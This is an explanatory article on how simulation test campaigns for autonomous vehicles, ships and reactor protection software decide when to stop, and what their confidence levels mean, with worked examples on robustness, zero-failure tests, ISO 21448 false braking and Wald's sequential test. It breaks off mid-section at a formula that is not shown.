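# Stopping rules and confidence guarantees in simulation-based testing of autonomous systems

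## How a simulation campaign can end, and what a confidence level says

Simulation-based testing runs the control software of a self-driving car, ship, aircraft or robot against a computer model of its surroundings to check how the machine behaves. Developers depend on it because real trials can be dangerous early in development, and because formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly, often fails to scale to a complete vehicle. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that treat the system as a black box, which means testers choose the inputs and record the outputs without needing to know how the system works internally.

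The number of possible tests is infinite, so every test campaign needs a stopping rule, which is a condition, stated in advance, under which testing ends and somebody gives a verdict. The verdict often includes a percentage, as in "verified with 99% confidence", which can mean several different things.

### From a scenario to a verdict

A small autonomous ferry, invented for this example, needs its collision avoidance tested. It sails north at up to 4 m/s, and another vessel approaches from its right. The other vessel's course and speed can vary. A *scenario* is one fully specified situation that the simulator can run, such as the vessel approaching on a course of 270 degrees (due west) at 4 m/s. The *parameter space* is the set of all scenarios the campaign is meant to cover, here every course from 225 to 315 degrees combined with every speed from 2 to 6 m/s. Car engineers call a description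 with a value for every parameter a "concrete scenario" and one with only ranges a "logical scenario", as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Two parameters make a very small space. If the wind can change every second, each second of the run adds a parameter, so the space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

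Some scenarios are also far more common than others. The *operating distribution*, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes how often each one occurs in real use. On a route that a 5 m/s passenger boat crosses every half hour, speeds near 5 m/s have a high probability.

The *requirement* is a precise statement of what the ferry must do in every run, here "always stay more than 50 m away from the other vessel". Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation introduced by Maler and Nickovic (2004) in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. A formula in this logic combines inequalities about measured quantities using "and", "or", "not" and time words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If *d* is the distance between the vessels in metres, the ferry's requirement over a three-minute run is "always, from 0 to 180 seconds,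 *d* − 50 > 0".

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a run came to breaking a rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it comfortably, but a little added noise is enough to make the other break it. They therefore give each run a *robustness*, a number that measures how much the signal can be disturbed before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give short rules for calculating it. The robustness of an inequality of the form "f is at least 0" is the value of f. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. It follows that "always" takes the smallest value over the time interval and "eventually" takes the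 largest.

For the ferry, then, the calculation is to subtract 50 from the distance at each moment and keep the lowest result. Here are two runs, one with the other vessel on course 270 at 4 m/s and one with it on course 240 at 6 m/s:

| Time (s) | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 600 | 435 | 270 | 140 | 85 | 175 | 335 |
| Run A, distance − 50 | 550 | 385 | 220 | 90 | **35** | 125 | 285 |
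| Run B, distance (m) | 600 | 345 | 110 | 42 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Run B, distance − 50 | 550 | 295 | 60 | **−8** | 200 | 450 | 700 |

Run A passes with a robustness of 35 m, and run B fails with a robustness of −8 m. The size of the robustness also matters, because by a theorem that Donzé and Maler restate, any run whose distances differ from run A's by less than 35 m at every moment also passes.

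The table shows one reading every 30 seconds, and the vessels could have come closer between readings. Their closing speed cannot exceed 10 m/s, so with a reading every second, the true minimum is at most 5 m below the lowest reading, and run A still passes. With a reading every 30 seconds, the true minimum could be as much as 150 m lower, so the readings can't show that run A passed. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions for bounding this error. Robustness also measures margin only in metres, so a ferry that satisfies "come within 10 m of the berth at some point in the next ten minutes" with one second to spare can score as well as one that arrived early. Donzé and Maler define a separate "time robustness" to measure the margin in time.

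### Three endings

Run B is a violation, and it can end the campaign immediately. An optimising search for such a run is called *falsification*. Corso and colleagues note that a safety requirement means that a certain bad event must never happen, so a single concrete counterexample is enough to show that the requirement is not met. To confirm the violation, the tester reruns the scenario with the same software and, if the simulator adds random sensor noise, the same random seed. If the result is 42 m again, the violation is confirmed. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, state the general principle that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever those circumstances repeat exactly. This conclusion requires no statistics, and it holds regardless of how the tester picked the scenario, how many runs came before it, or whether someone watching the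 results wanted a particular outcome. The run does not show how often the ferry would meet such a vessel.

The campaign may instead end because no run has violated the requirement and the runs satisfy the stopping rule. The testers then declare the system verified. This verdict also covers scenarios that nobody ran, so the testers need an argument for extending the results to them. Corso and colleagues describe two broad kinds. In the first, testers estimate the probability of failure and stop when they have high confidence that it is below a threshold. In the second, they measure how well the runs fill the space of possible scenarios. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. If the ferry's developer tests speeds of 2, 4 and 6 m/s on a fixed course, the dispersion along that line is 1 m/s. Whether that is small enough depends on how abruptly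 the outcome changes with speed, which dispersion doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues object more broadly that a campaign can reach 100% coverage by some criterion and still leave the remaining risk unknown.

A campaign can also end because the computing budget runs out. Suppose a developer planned about 4,600 random runs, enough to support a violation probability below 0.1% at 99% confidence, but the budget ran out after 1,000 runs without a violation. Those runs neither establish nor refute the planned claim. They do support a weaker one, a violation probability below about 0.46% at the same confidence, but only if they were independent draws from the operating distribution and the decision to stop did not depend on the results. The figure would not apply if a falsification algorithm had chosen the 1,000 scenarios, because such an algorithm picks unusual ones. An inconclusive campaign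 therefore needs statistical analysis as much as a successful one does if its results are to be used.

### "Never" and "rarely"

The claims "no scenario in the space violates the requirement" and "a randomly drawn scenario rarely violates it" differ substantially, and not only in strength.

The second is a claim about the *violation probability*. Zhao and colleagues call it the probability of failure per scenario and define it as

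$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

where *D* is the parameter space, *I(x)* is 1 if scenario *x* causes a failure and 0 if it does not, and *Op(x)* is the operating distribution. In words: add up the failing scenarios, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Suppose the ferry fails only when the other vessel travels at between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s, and one meeting in a thousand falls in that window. The "never" claim is then false, but the "rarely" claim is true, with θ = 0.001. If the same software ran on a route where a regular boat cruises at 4.65 m/s, θ might be 0.3, even though the parameter space and the set of failing scenarios would be the same. The "rarely" claim therefore has no meaning until somebody specifies an operating distribution, while the "never" claim doesn't depend on one.

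The weighting also matters when a campaign splits its runs between kinds of situation. If crossings make up 90% of meetings and fail 0.1% of the time, while overtakings make up 10% and fail 2% of the time, θ is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.29%. A tester who ran equal numbers of both and pooled the results would expect a failure rate of 1.05%.

Random sampling can provide good evidence that failures are rare, but almost none that they never happen. If one meeting in a million falls into a failing window, a million random runs have about a 37% chance of missing that window entirely. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the two claims need different kinds of reasoning. An engineer could therefore believe a claim of perfection but find a claimed failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ absurd. The first might rest on non-probabilistic reasoning, such as analysis of a small and simple system, whereas anyone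 making the second accepts that the system has faults and asserts that their effect is vanishingly small.

### What the 99% is a probability of

An example from a nuclear plant helps distinguish the two main meanings of a confidence level. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility that offered to show its regulator, by testing, that a reactor's software-based protection system would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. A demand is a set of sensor readings that require the reactor to shut down, and the utility had a simulator that could produce demands as they would arise in real operation. It planned to run 5,000 demands and see no failures. For 99% confidence, the exact number of failure-free demands needed is 4,603.

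In the frequentist interpretation, the system's failure probability is fixed but unknown, and only the demands the simulator produces are random. A system exactly at the limit of 0.001 would get through 4,603 demands without a failure in about one campaign out of a hundred. The *confidence level* is thus a property of the procedure. If the whole campaign were repeated many times, the upper bound it yields would lie above the true value in at least 99% of the repetitions. This does not mean that 99% of the systems that pass are good enough. If a company only ever submitted systems slightly worse than the limit, about one in a hundred would pass, and none of those would be good enough.

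The standard notation can make a confidence bound look like a statement of belief about the failure probability. For a campaign with *N* runs and no failures, Corso and colleagues give the bound Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²), but the inequality behind it (Hoeffding's) is about the randomness of the sample. The bound is also very loose for rare failures. For the reactor's target, it would require about 2.6 million failure-free demands, when 4,603 are enough.

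In the Bayesian reading, the confidence level is a *posterior probability*, the assessor's degree of belief about the system itself after the test. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure probability before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and find that 4,602 failure-free demands raise the belief that the true value is below 0.001 to 99%. This is one demand fewer than the frequentist calculation requires.

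The near-tie comes from the choice of prior. Taken literally, this prior is strange, because it assigns a 50% chance, before testing, that a reactor protection system fails on more than half its demands. A more favourable prior would shorten the test, but the result would be only as good as the reasons for the prior. Zhao and colleagues describe a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to only a few partial beliefs, considers every prior compatible with them and reports the most pessimistic result.

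Neither reading holds under every kind of misuse. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system put through the 4,603-demand test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its failure probability and even if nobody repairs it. This is a crude form of *optional stopping*, which means checking results repeatedly and ending the test when they look good.

Safety engineers also use "confidence" for something wider, the trust they place in a whole argument. That argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a documented body of evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this trust as a probability as well, one that has to absorb doubts about the assumptions and the reasoning as well as the data. They then ask what it implies about the next demand. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − *x* that the failure probability is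 below *y*, and will say no more than that. In the worst case all the remaining doubt sits on a system that always fails, and the chance of failure on a random demand is

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

With *y* = 0.001 and 99% confidence, the worst-case failure probability is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure the expert vouched for. That case is extreme, but real assessors' beliefs show a milder form of the same effect. In an experiment with 12 experts, three doubted the system altogether and were set aside. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was no worse than 0.01, but the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was also 0.01, because they allowed a small chance that it was much higher.

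A percentage from a simulation campaign is only one input to this wider judgement. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a safety case by four criteria: whether its logic is sound, what the probabilities are, how well it withstands deliberate challenge, and which risks remain.

### Beliefs about a whole function

So far the unknown has been a single number, but a tester can also treat robustness as an unknown function over the parameter space. Each run gives its value at one point. A *surrogate model* is a statistical model, fitted to the completed runs, that predicts the robustness of untested scenarios with little computation. The *Gaussian process* is a common choice because it gives a normal distribution for the robustness of each untested scenario, with the mean as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty.

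For example, suppose the other vessel's course is fixed at 270 degrees and only its speed, *x*, varies. Three runs, at 2, 4 and 6 m/s, gave robustness values of 80, 35 and 60 m. The tester wants to estimate the value at 5 m/s.

The model needs a starting assumption, which has two parts. One is a prior mean *m*, say 50 m. The other is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the robustness values at two speeds go together. A standard one is

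$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *s* is the typical size of departures from the mean, say 30 m, and ℓ is the *length scale*, which determines how far apart two scenarios can be and still inform each other. With ℓ = 1 m/s, speeds 1 m/s apart have a correlation of 0.61, and speeds 3 m/s apart have a correlation of 0.01. After the runs, the mean and variance at an untested speed are

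$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x)$$

where **y** lists the three results, **1** is a list of ones, *K* is the 3 × 3 table of kernel values between the tested speeds, and **k**(*x*) lists the kernel values between the new speed and each tested one. (If the simulator is noisy, the noise variance goes onto the diagonal of *K*.)

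The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the runs' differences from it. At 5 m/s with ℓ = 1, the weights on the three runs are about −0.06, 0.54 and 0.53. The results differ from the prior mean of 50 m by +30, −15 and +10 m, so the prediction is 50 − 4.7, or about 45 m. The runs reduce the variance from 900 to about 313, which gives a standard deviation of 17.7 m. With this mean and standard deviation, the probability that the ferry violates the requirement at 5 m/s is about 0.5%.

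Now change the length scale and nothing else:

| Length scale ℓ (m/s) | Predicted robustness at 5 m/s (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Probability of a violation there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 45.3 | 17.7 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 40.3 | 4.0 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

Depending on the length scale, the same three runs can support anything from mild worry to near-certainty. Software usually estimates the length scale from the runs, but three runs provide very little information about it. The results **y** also do not appear in the variance formula, so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tester has looked, and a surprising result does not widen it. If the ferry failed only between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s, a model with a length scale of 2 m/s would make a wrong prediction there with high confidence.

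Even with the right length scale, a probability at 5 m/s is a *pointwise* statement, which concerns one scenario. A *joint* statement concerns every scenario at once and is harder to justify. Suppose a hundred untested scenarios each have a 99% probability of passing. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all of them pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all pass or fail together, it is 99%, and with the least favourable dependence it could be zero. A rule that ends a ship campaign when the Gaussian process predicts no violation therefore needs the joint probability if its conclusion is to cover the whole parameter space.

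The kernel specifies how the outcomes depend on each other, so a tester can calculate the joint probability. One way is to draw many complete robustness curves from the fitted model and count the share that never fall below zero. The same curves also give a posterior for the violation probability θ. Each curve's value of θ is the total probability that the operating distribution assigns to scenarios where the curve is negative, and the distribution of these values across curves is the posterior. Its mean is the average of the pointwise violation probabilities, weighted by the operating distribution. In the hundred-scenario example, if all scenarios are equally common, that mean is 1% however the outcomes depend on each other, but the probability that no scenario fails can be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

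## Automatic emergency braking: a fixed amount of failure-free testing

The simplest stopping rule needs no surrogate model. The tester fixes an amount of testing in advance and accepts the system only if it completes the testing without a violation. The reactor test of 4,603 demands used this rule. The same rule, measured in kilometres, appears in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction in the vehicle.

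One of the standard's worked examples is automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. A radar echo from a manhole cover or a drinks can may look like an obstacle, and the car then brakes hard unnecessarily, surprising the driver behind. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), defines the hazardous case as braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

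### How much false braking is acceptable?

The 2022 edition uses human driving as the benchmark: the system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the calculation. Engineers take the distance *M* that all vehicles drive in a year and divide it by the number *A* of rear-end collisions in that year. The result is the average distance between collisions:

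$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

For example, if *M* is 600 billion km and *A* is 200,000 collisions (both figures are invented), *B* is 3 million km, so the acceptable rate *r* is one false braking per 3 million km. A cautious engineer uses the highest plausible *M* and the lowest plausible *A*, and adds a safety factor. Another factor corrects for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake.

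This benchmark is too strict in one respect, because most false brakings don't end in a collision. It is also too lenient, because it counts every rear-end collision as one the system could prevent, and no such system can prevent them all.

An annex to the 2022 edition deals with this strictness by splitting the rate of harm into factors: the rate of false braking and the probabilities that it happens where it can do harm, that nobody can avert the harm, and that the harm is severe. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases. Then one false braking in 50 causes a collision, and if every collision counts as harm, the acceptable rate rises to one false braking per 60,000 km. In the 2019 edition, engineers obtain this share by running many simulations of two cars at the same speed, with random gaps and reaction times.

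Those two percentages make the required test 50 times shorter, so their accuracy matters. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies three faults in the annex's method. First, each probability in the formula depends only on the factor just before it, when it should depend on all the earlier ones. Second, the formula covers a single hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same injury. In the paper's example, ice falling from a truck can hit a car that follows too closely, or one that swerves and then fails to get out of the way, and the combined risk has to stay within one limit. Third, and this seems the most serious fault in practice, the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the system under test. If the braking system's false alarms happen mostly in dense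 traffic, a car will be close behind in far more than 20% of them.

### From a rate to a distance

The standard models false brakings as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in a distance τ is then e^(−*r*τ) for a system exactly at the acceptable limit, and lower for any worse system. If such systems may pass with a probability of at most α, the tester sets e^(−*r*τ) equal to α and solves for the distance:

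$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{r}$$

The confidence level is 1 − α. (The standard itself uses α for the confidence level, so its formula has ln(1 − α) instead.) For a limit of one false braking per 3 million km, the distances are:

| Confidence | Failure-free distance | Chance that a system at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3.0 million km | 37% |
| 95% | 9.0 million km | 5% |
| 99% | 13.8 million km | 1% |

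The standard doesn't require any particular confidence level. The 2019 edition notes that at 63% confidence the required distance is 1/*r*, but more than a third of systems exactly at the limit would pass. Betschinske and colleagues put the 2022 example at 67% and calculate that 99% confidence takes 4.6 times the distance, but that ratio is relative to 63% and should be about 4.2 relative to 67%.

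Simulation campaigns usually count runs instead of kilometres. If each run independently violates the requirement with probability θ, then *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. To support the claim that θ is below θ₀, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\theta_0)}$$

It takes 299 failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The number of runs is approximately three divided by the probability limit.

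### What the rule costs a good system

The confidence level limits the chance that a bad system passes, but not the chance that a good one fails. A system with a true violation probability of 0.1% is ten times better than the 1% claim requires, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs, which would fail it. To pass with 95% probability, a system would need a violation probability of about 0.017%, 58 times lower than the claimed 1%.

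The tester can reduce this cost by deciding in advance to tolerate a few violations in a longer test. The same 95% confidence that θ is below 1% then requires:

| Violations allowed | Runs required | Chance that a system with θ = 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

This option is often unavailable for safety-critical software because, as Littlewood and Wright note, assessors commonly demand that developers remove every known fault. Developers then repair the software after each violation, so the runs counted before the repair tested a different version.

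### Why a failed test may not continue

If a tester plans 299 runs, sees one violation, and then extends to the table's 473-run test, which allows one violation, the result no longer carries 95% confidence. Each test is valid at that level only when chosen in advance. A system with θ = 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 runs, and another 2.6% chance of having one violation by then and none in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the real confidence level is about 92%. Every further extension lowers it again. Wald's sequential test avoids the problem by accounting for repeated looks at the results from the start.

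Under the fixed rule, the developer must repair the system after a failure and begin a new test. Even so, a system can eventually pass without having improved. If ten successive repairs all leave θ at 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten versions passes its own 299-run test is 40%.

The 2019 edition also warns that after an early failure the extra testing may have to be longer than the original test. A Bayesian calculation shows why. It uses a flat prior on the rate of false braking and assumes no benefit from the repair, which might not have worked. Reaching 95% confidence in the 3-million-km limit then takes 9.0 million km in total with no events, or 14.2 million km with one. If the event came after 300,000 km, the car still has to drive 13.9 million km. If it came after 8 million km, the car has to drive another 6.2 million km, which is less than the 9.0 million km needed for a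 full restart.

The type of failure can matter even more. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They use conservative Bayesian inference to work out the worst case for an example in which the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To return to 95% confidence, an assessor needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions if they don't know which kind of failure it was, and about 10¹³ if they do.

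If that second assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one kind of error, no amount of further success is enough. A sceptic could have believed this, and would take a single such error as proof that the monitor isn't good. These are worst cases, and the figure of 10¹³ depends on an assumed minimum probability for each kind of error, but they show that leaving out detail can make a supposedly cautious calculation too optimistic.

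### Four assumptions behind the formula

**Independent runs.** Suppose a tester runs 300 simulations, made up of ten near-copies of each of 30 situations, and the copies of each situation always pass or fail together. The tester has made only 30 independent observations. If all of them pass, they support a violation probability below 9.5%, rather than the bound of 1% that 300 independent passes would support. Salako and Muhammad note that road data can cluster by route and weather.

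They also calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free results accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. Confidence can fall without any failures because, if conditions persist, a long failure-free record could also come from an unreliable system going through a very long benign stretch.

The formula assumes a **constant failure rate**, so it treats the first kilometre and the nine-millionth as equally risky. Changing traffic or a sensor that degrades with age can make this assumption false. A test period without failures is then weak evidence about the failure rate a year later.

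**Unchanged software.** The 2019 edition sketches a typical development history, in which the distance between unintended behaviours grows as engineers fix faults and drops when they add features. Kilometres accumulated before a change therefore can't automatically count towards the test of the new version. Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch writes in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that testing has to start all over again after every change to the function or its environment.

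**Runs drawn from real use.** A car might brake falsely once per 10 million km on clear roads but once per 100,000 km in snow. If 5% of real driving is in snow, the average is one false braking per 1.7 million km, well above the acceptable rate of one per 3 million. This car would pass a 9-million-km test about 0.5% of the time if the test included the right share of snow, and 41% of the time if it were run in summer. The 2019 edition accordingly gives a sample plan for collecting data, with 35% of it at night, 5% in fog and 5% in snow. In a simulator, the tester has to reproduce such proportions when drawing the scenarios.

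### Whole vehicles

False braking is only one behaviour of one function. The natural benchmark for a whole self-driving car is deaths, which are much rarer per kilometre than rear-end collisions. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to demonstrate safety by test driving alone. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to do this. Some of the claims that Kalra and Paddock considered would require hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years.

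Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged by then was about 1.3 million miles. The comparison with 2016 fleets is out of date, but the 275 million miles follow from the formula and the death rate, regardless of fleet size. Testing against more frequent events takes less distance. Burton's example uses German crash statistics, with 3.85 million km between collisions, and requires 11.6 million collision-free km at 95% confidence.

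### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten proposals for getting the same assurance from less road testing. For each one, they asked whether engineers can calculate the reduction in testing, what threatens the validity of the result, what is still needed to apply the method, and whether it works without access to the system's internals.

| Approach | How it shortens the test | Main obstacle |
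|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Allows for false brakings that do no harm | Overlooked dependencies between the factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent precursor | The link to the failure may differ between systems |
| Redundant channels | Gives each channel an easier target | Shared weaknesses |
| Lower confidence | Accepts a shorter distance | Weakens the claim itself |
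| Sequential testing | Allows a decision as data arrive | Badly chosen hypotheses void the guarantee |
| Bayesian statistics | Gives credit for earlier knowledge | No agreed way to turn that knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads | No worked-out conversion back to normal driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Sensitive to how engineers measure a near miss |
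| Virtual road test | Replays old recordings through new software | New sensors would have recorded something different |
| Scenario-based testing | Runs selected situations | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Three approaches did well: splitting the acceptance criterion, sequential testing, and redundancy. Their savings can be calculated and none has a major gap, but all three lack practical guidance. Redundancy also requires detailed knowledge of the system, and a second, fully independent emergency braking system would rarely be economical.

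The precursor method suits emergency braking because the software makes many false collision predictions that never lead to braking. If one false prediction in 50 triggers the brakes, the acceptable rate of false predictions is 50 times the acceptable rate of false braking, and engineers can check it with far less driving. But they first have to establish that ratio, and its uncertainty uses up part of the permitted error. Recordings from an older car could supply the ratio, but only if the engineers can show that false predictions are distributed the same way in both data sets.

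Extreme value analysis also uses events that happen more often than the failure. It fits a statistical distribution to the closest near misses and extrapolates from it to estimate the collision rate. Betschinske and colleagues report that earlier studies by Åsljung and colleagues used this method to estimate collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than the zero-failure test requires. However, the estimates varied considerably with the measure of closeness.

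The reviewers rightly conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify a shorter test. A flat prior gives the same test distance as the standard's formula. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on very low failure rates and cuts the distance at 95% confidence by 36% before anyone has learned anything about the car.

They describe their ratings as subjective. The supplier Continental funded the work. They single out the precursor method and extreme value analysis as especially important for further research, and they have published their own proposals on both. Their negative findings are easier to trust because those findings also apply to these two methods.

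They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace road testing. Simulators don't yet reproduce sensors, vehicles and surroundings accurately enough, and the only evidence they found for converting old recordings to new sensors was a company's 2021 press release. A list of scenarios probably can't include every influence that matters on a real road. Scenario-based testing also assumes that the outcome changes smoothly between neighbouring tested values, which earlier work has shown is not always true. Engineers also need recordings of real traffic to check whether a set of scenarios covers it, so even a campaign run entirely in a simulator would still require driving on real roads.

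## Sequential tests: deciding after every simulation run whether to stop

A simulator delivers each result as soon as the run ends, which makes optional stopping especially tempting. A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run because its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

### How much damage repeated looks do

Usama and Qadir (2026) measured the damage by simulation in *Where Did the Update Go?*. The paper is about updates to language models, but its simulated data are independent yes-or-no results with a fixed failure rate, the usual model of a simulation campaign. The goal was to certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact upper limit on a failure rate for a given number of runs and failures. With no failures, the bound gives the same answer as the fixed-length formula for emergency braking.

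They then simulated 2,000 campaigns on a system with a failure rate of exactly 2%. Calculating the bound once, after 20,000 runs, certified the system in 4.4% of campaigns, as expected. Recalculating it every five runs and stopping at the first favourable result certified the system in 33%.

A slightly worse system, with a rate of 2.5%, never passed the single check but passed the repeated checks in 5.9% of campaigns. Half of those passes came within the first 240 runs, so they mostly reflect lucky early results. If a system is exactly at the limit, its observed rate keeps fluctuating around 2%, so a tester with unlimited time would eventually see it pass.

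### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, originally for quality control in factories. It is called the sequential probability ratio test. The tester begins by naming two violation probabilities, one unacceptable and one acceptable, for example 1% and 0.1%. After *s* passes and *k* violations, the tester calculates how much better the acceptable value explains the results than the unacceptable one:

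$$\Lambda = \frac{0.001^k \times 0.999^s}{0.01^k \times 0.99^s}$$

Each pass multiplies Λ by about 1.009, and each violation divides it by 10. The tester accepts the system when Λ rises to an upper threshold *A*, rejects it when Λ falls to a lower threshold *B*, and otherwise runs another simulation.

To find *A*, consider any sequence of results that ends in acceptance. Since Λ is at least *A* at that point, the sequence is at least *A* times as probable for the acceptable system as for the unacceptable one. Adding up all such sequences gives

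$$P(\text{accept} \mid 1\%) \le \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid 0.1\%)}{A}$$

If the tester is willing to accept the bad system 5% of the time and wants to accept the good one 95% of the time, *A* should be 0.95/0.05, or 19. The same reasoning for rejection gives *B* = 1/19. Because the inequality holds for each sequence separately, whatever its length, the tester can check the results after every run without invalidating these error rates.

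Taking logarithms reduces the rule to counting passes and violations. A pass adds 0.00905 to ln Λ, a violation subtracts 2.303, and the thresholds are at plus and minus 2.944. Without any violations, acceptance takes 326 passes (2.944/0.00905, rounded up). Each violation means about 254 more passes are needed.

| Violations so far | Accept at this many passes | Reject if the latest violation came after at most this many passes |
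|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

Suppose the ferry violates its requirement on run 100. The campaign continues, and the tester accepts the ferry at run 581 if there are no more violations. If a second violation occurs on run 150, the tester rejects the ferry immediately.

The thresholds are slightly inexact because the last run usually carries Λ past one of them. A pass overshoots very little, but a violation can overshoot by a lot. In this example, the true error rates are 5.1% for accepting the 1% system and 2.3% for rejecting the 0.1% system. A tester who must keep the first rate below 5% can set *A* to 20, which raises the number of passes needed to accept a system with no failures from 326 to 332. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) offers a more refined correction.

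### When the truth lies between the two values

A real system is unlikely to have a violation probability of exactly 0.1% or 1%. The same test gives these results for other values:

| True violation probability | Chance of acceptance | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 415 |
| 0.2% | 89% | 495 |
| 0.39% | 56% | 530 |
| 0.5% | 38% | 480 |
| 1% | 5% | 250 |

The campaign takes longest when the violation rate is about 0.39%, because passes and violations then cancel out on average and Λ has no tendency to move either way. The two verdicts are nearly equally likely at that rate. Statisticians call the range between the two named values the indifference region because the tester is assumed not to mind which verdict a system in that range receives. A regulator might mind, since a system at 0.5% has five times the violation rate the tester called acceptable and still passes 38%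 of the time. Acceptance therefore supports the claim "below 1%", and it would be a mistake to report it as "about 0.1%".

Moving the two values closer together narrows the region but makes the test longer. With 0.5% as the acceptable value, even a campaign without violations needs 585 passes.

A fixed-length test with both error rates below 5% would take 628 runs and allow two violations, so Wald's test saves about a third of the runs on a good system and more than half on a bad one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at the two named values. An individual campaign can still take longer than the fixed-length test. For example, a campaign with two early violations needs at least 837 runs to end in acceptance. If the budget runs out before Wald's test reaches a decision, the system is neither accepted nor rejected.

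Like the fixed-length rule, Wald's test assumes that runs are independent and that the software does not change. If developers repair the ferry's software after the violation on run 100, the test of the new version therefore starts again at Λ = 1.

### Statistical model checking: the Toyota engine controller

Statistical model checking applies such tests to formal requirements. A simulator produces random runs, a program checks each one against a formula, and a statistical test determines whether a large enough share of runs satisfies it. The method treats the system as a black box, so it also works for learned controllers. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applies it to a car that must climb a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

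A well-known test case comes from Toyota. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues published a set of engine-control models because researchers lacked open examples of industrial problems. The controller regulates the air-to-fuel ratio, which affects fuel economy and emissions. *DRYVR* (2017) lists the controller's four modes: start-up, normal, power-up and sensor failure.

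*SENTIL* (2026) gives one of the requirements in signal temporal logic:

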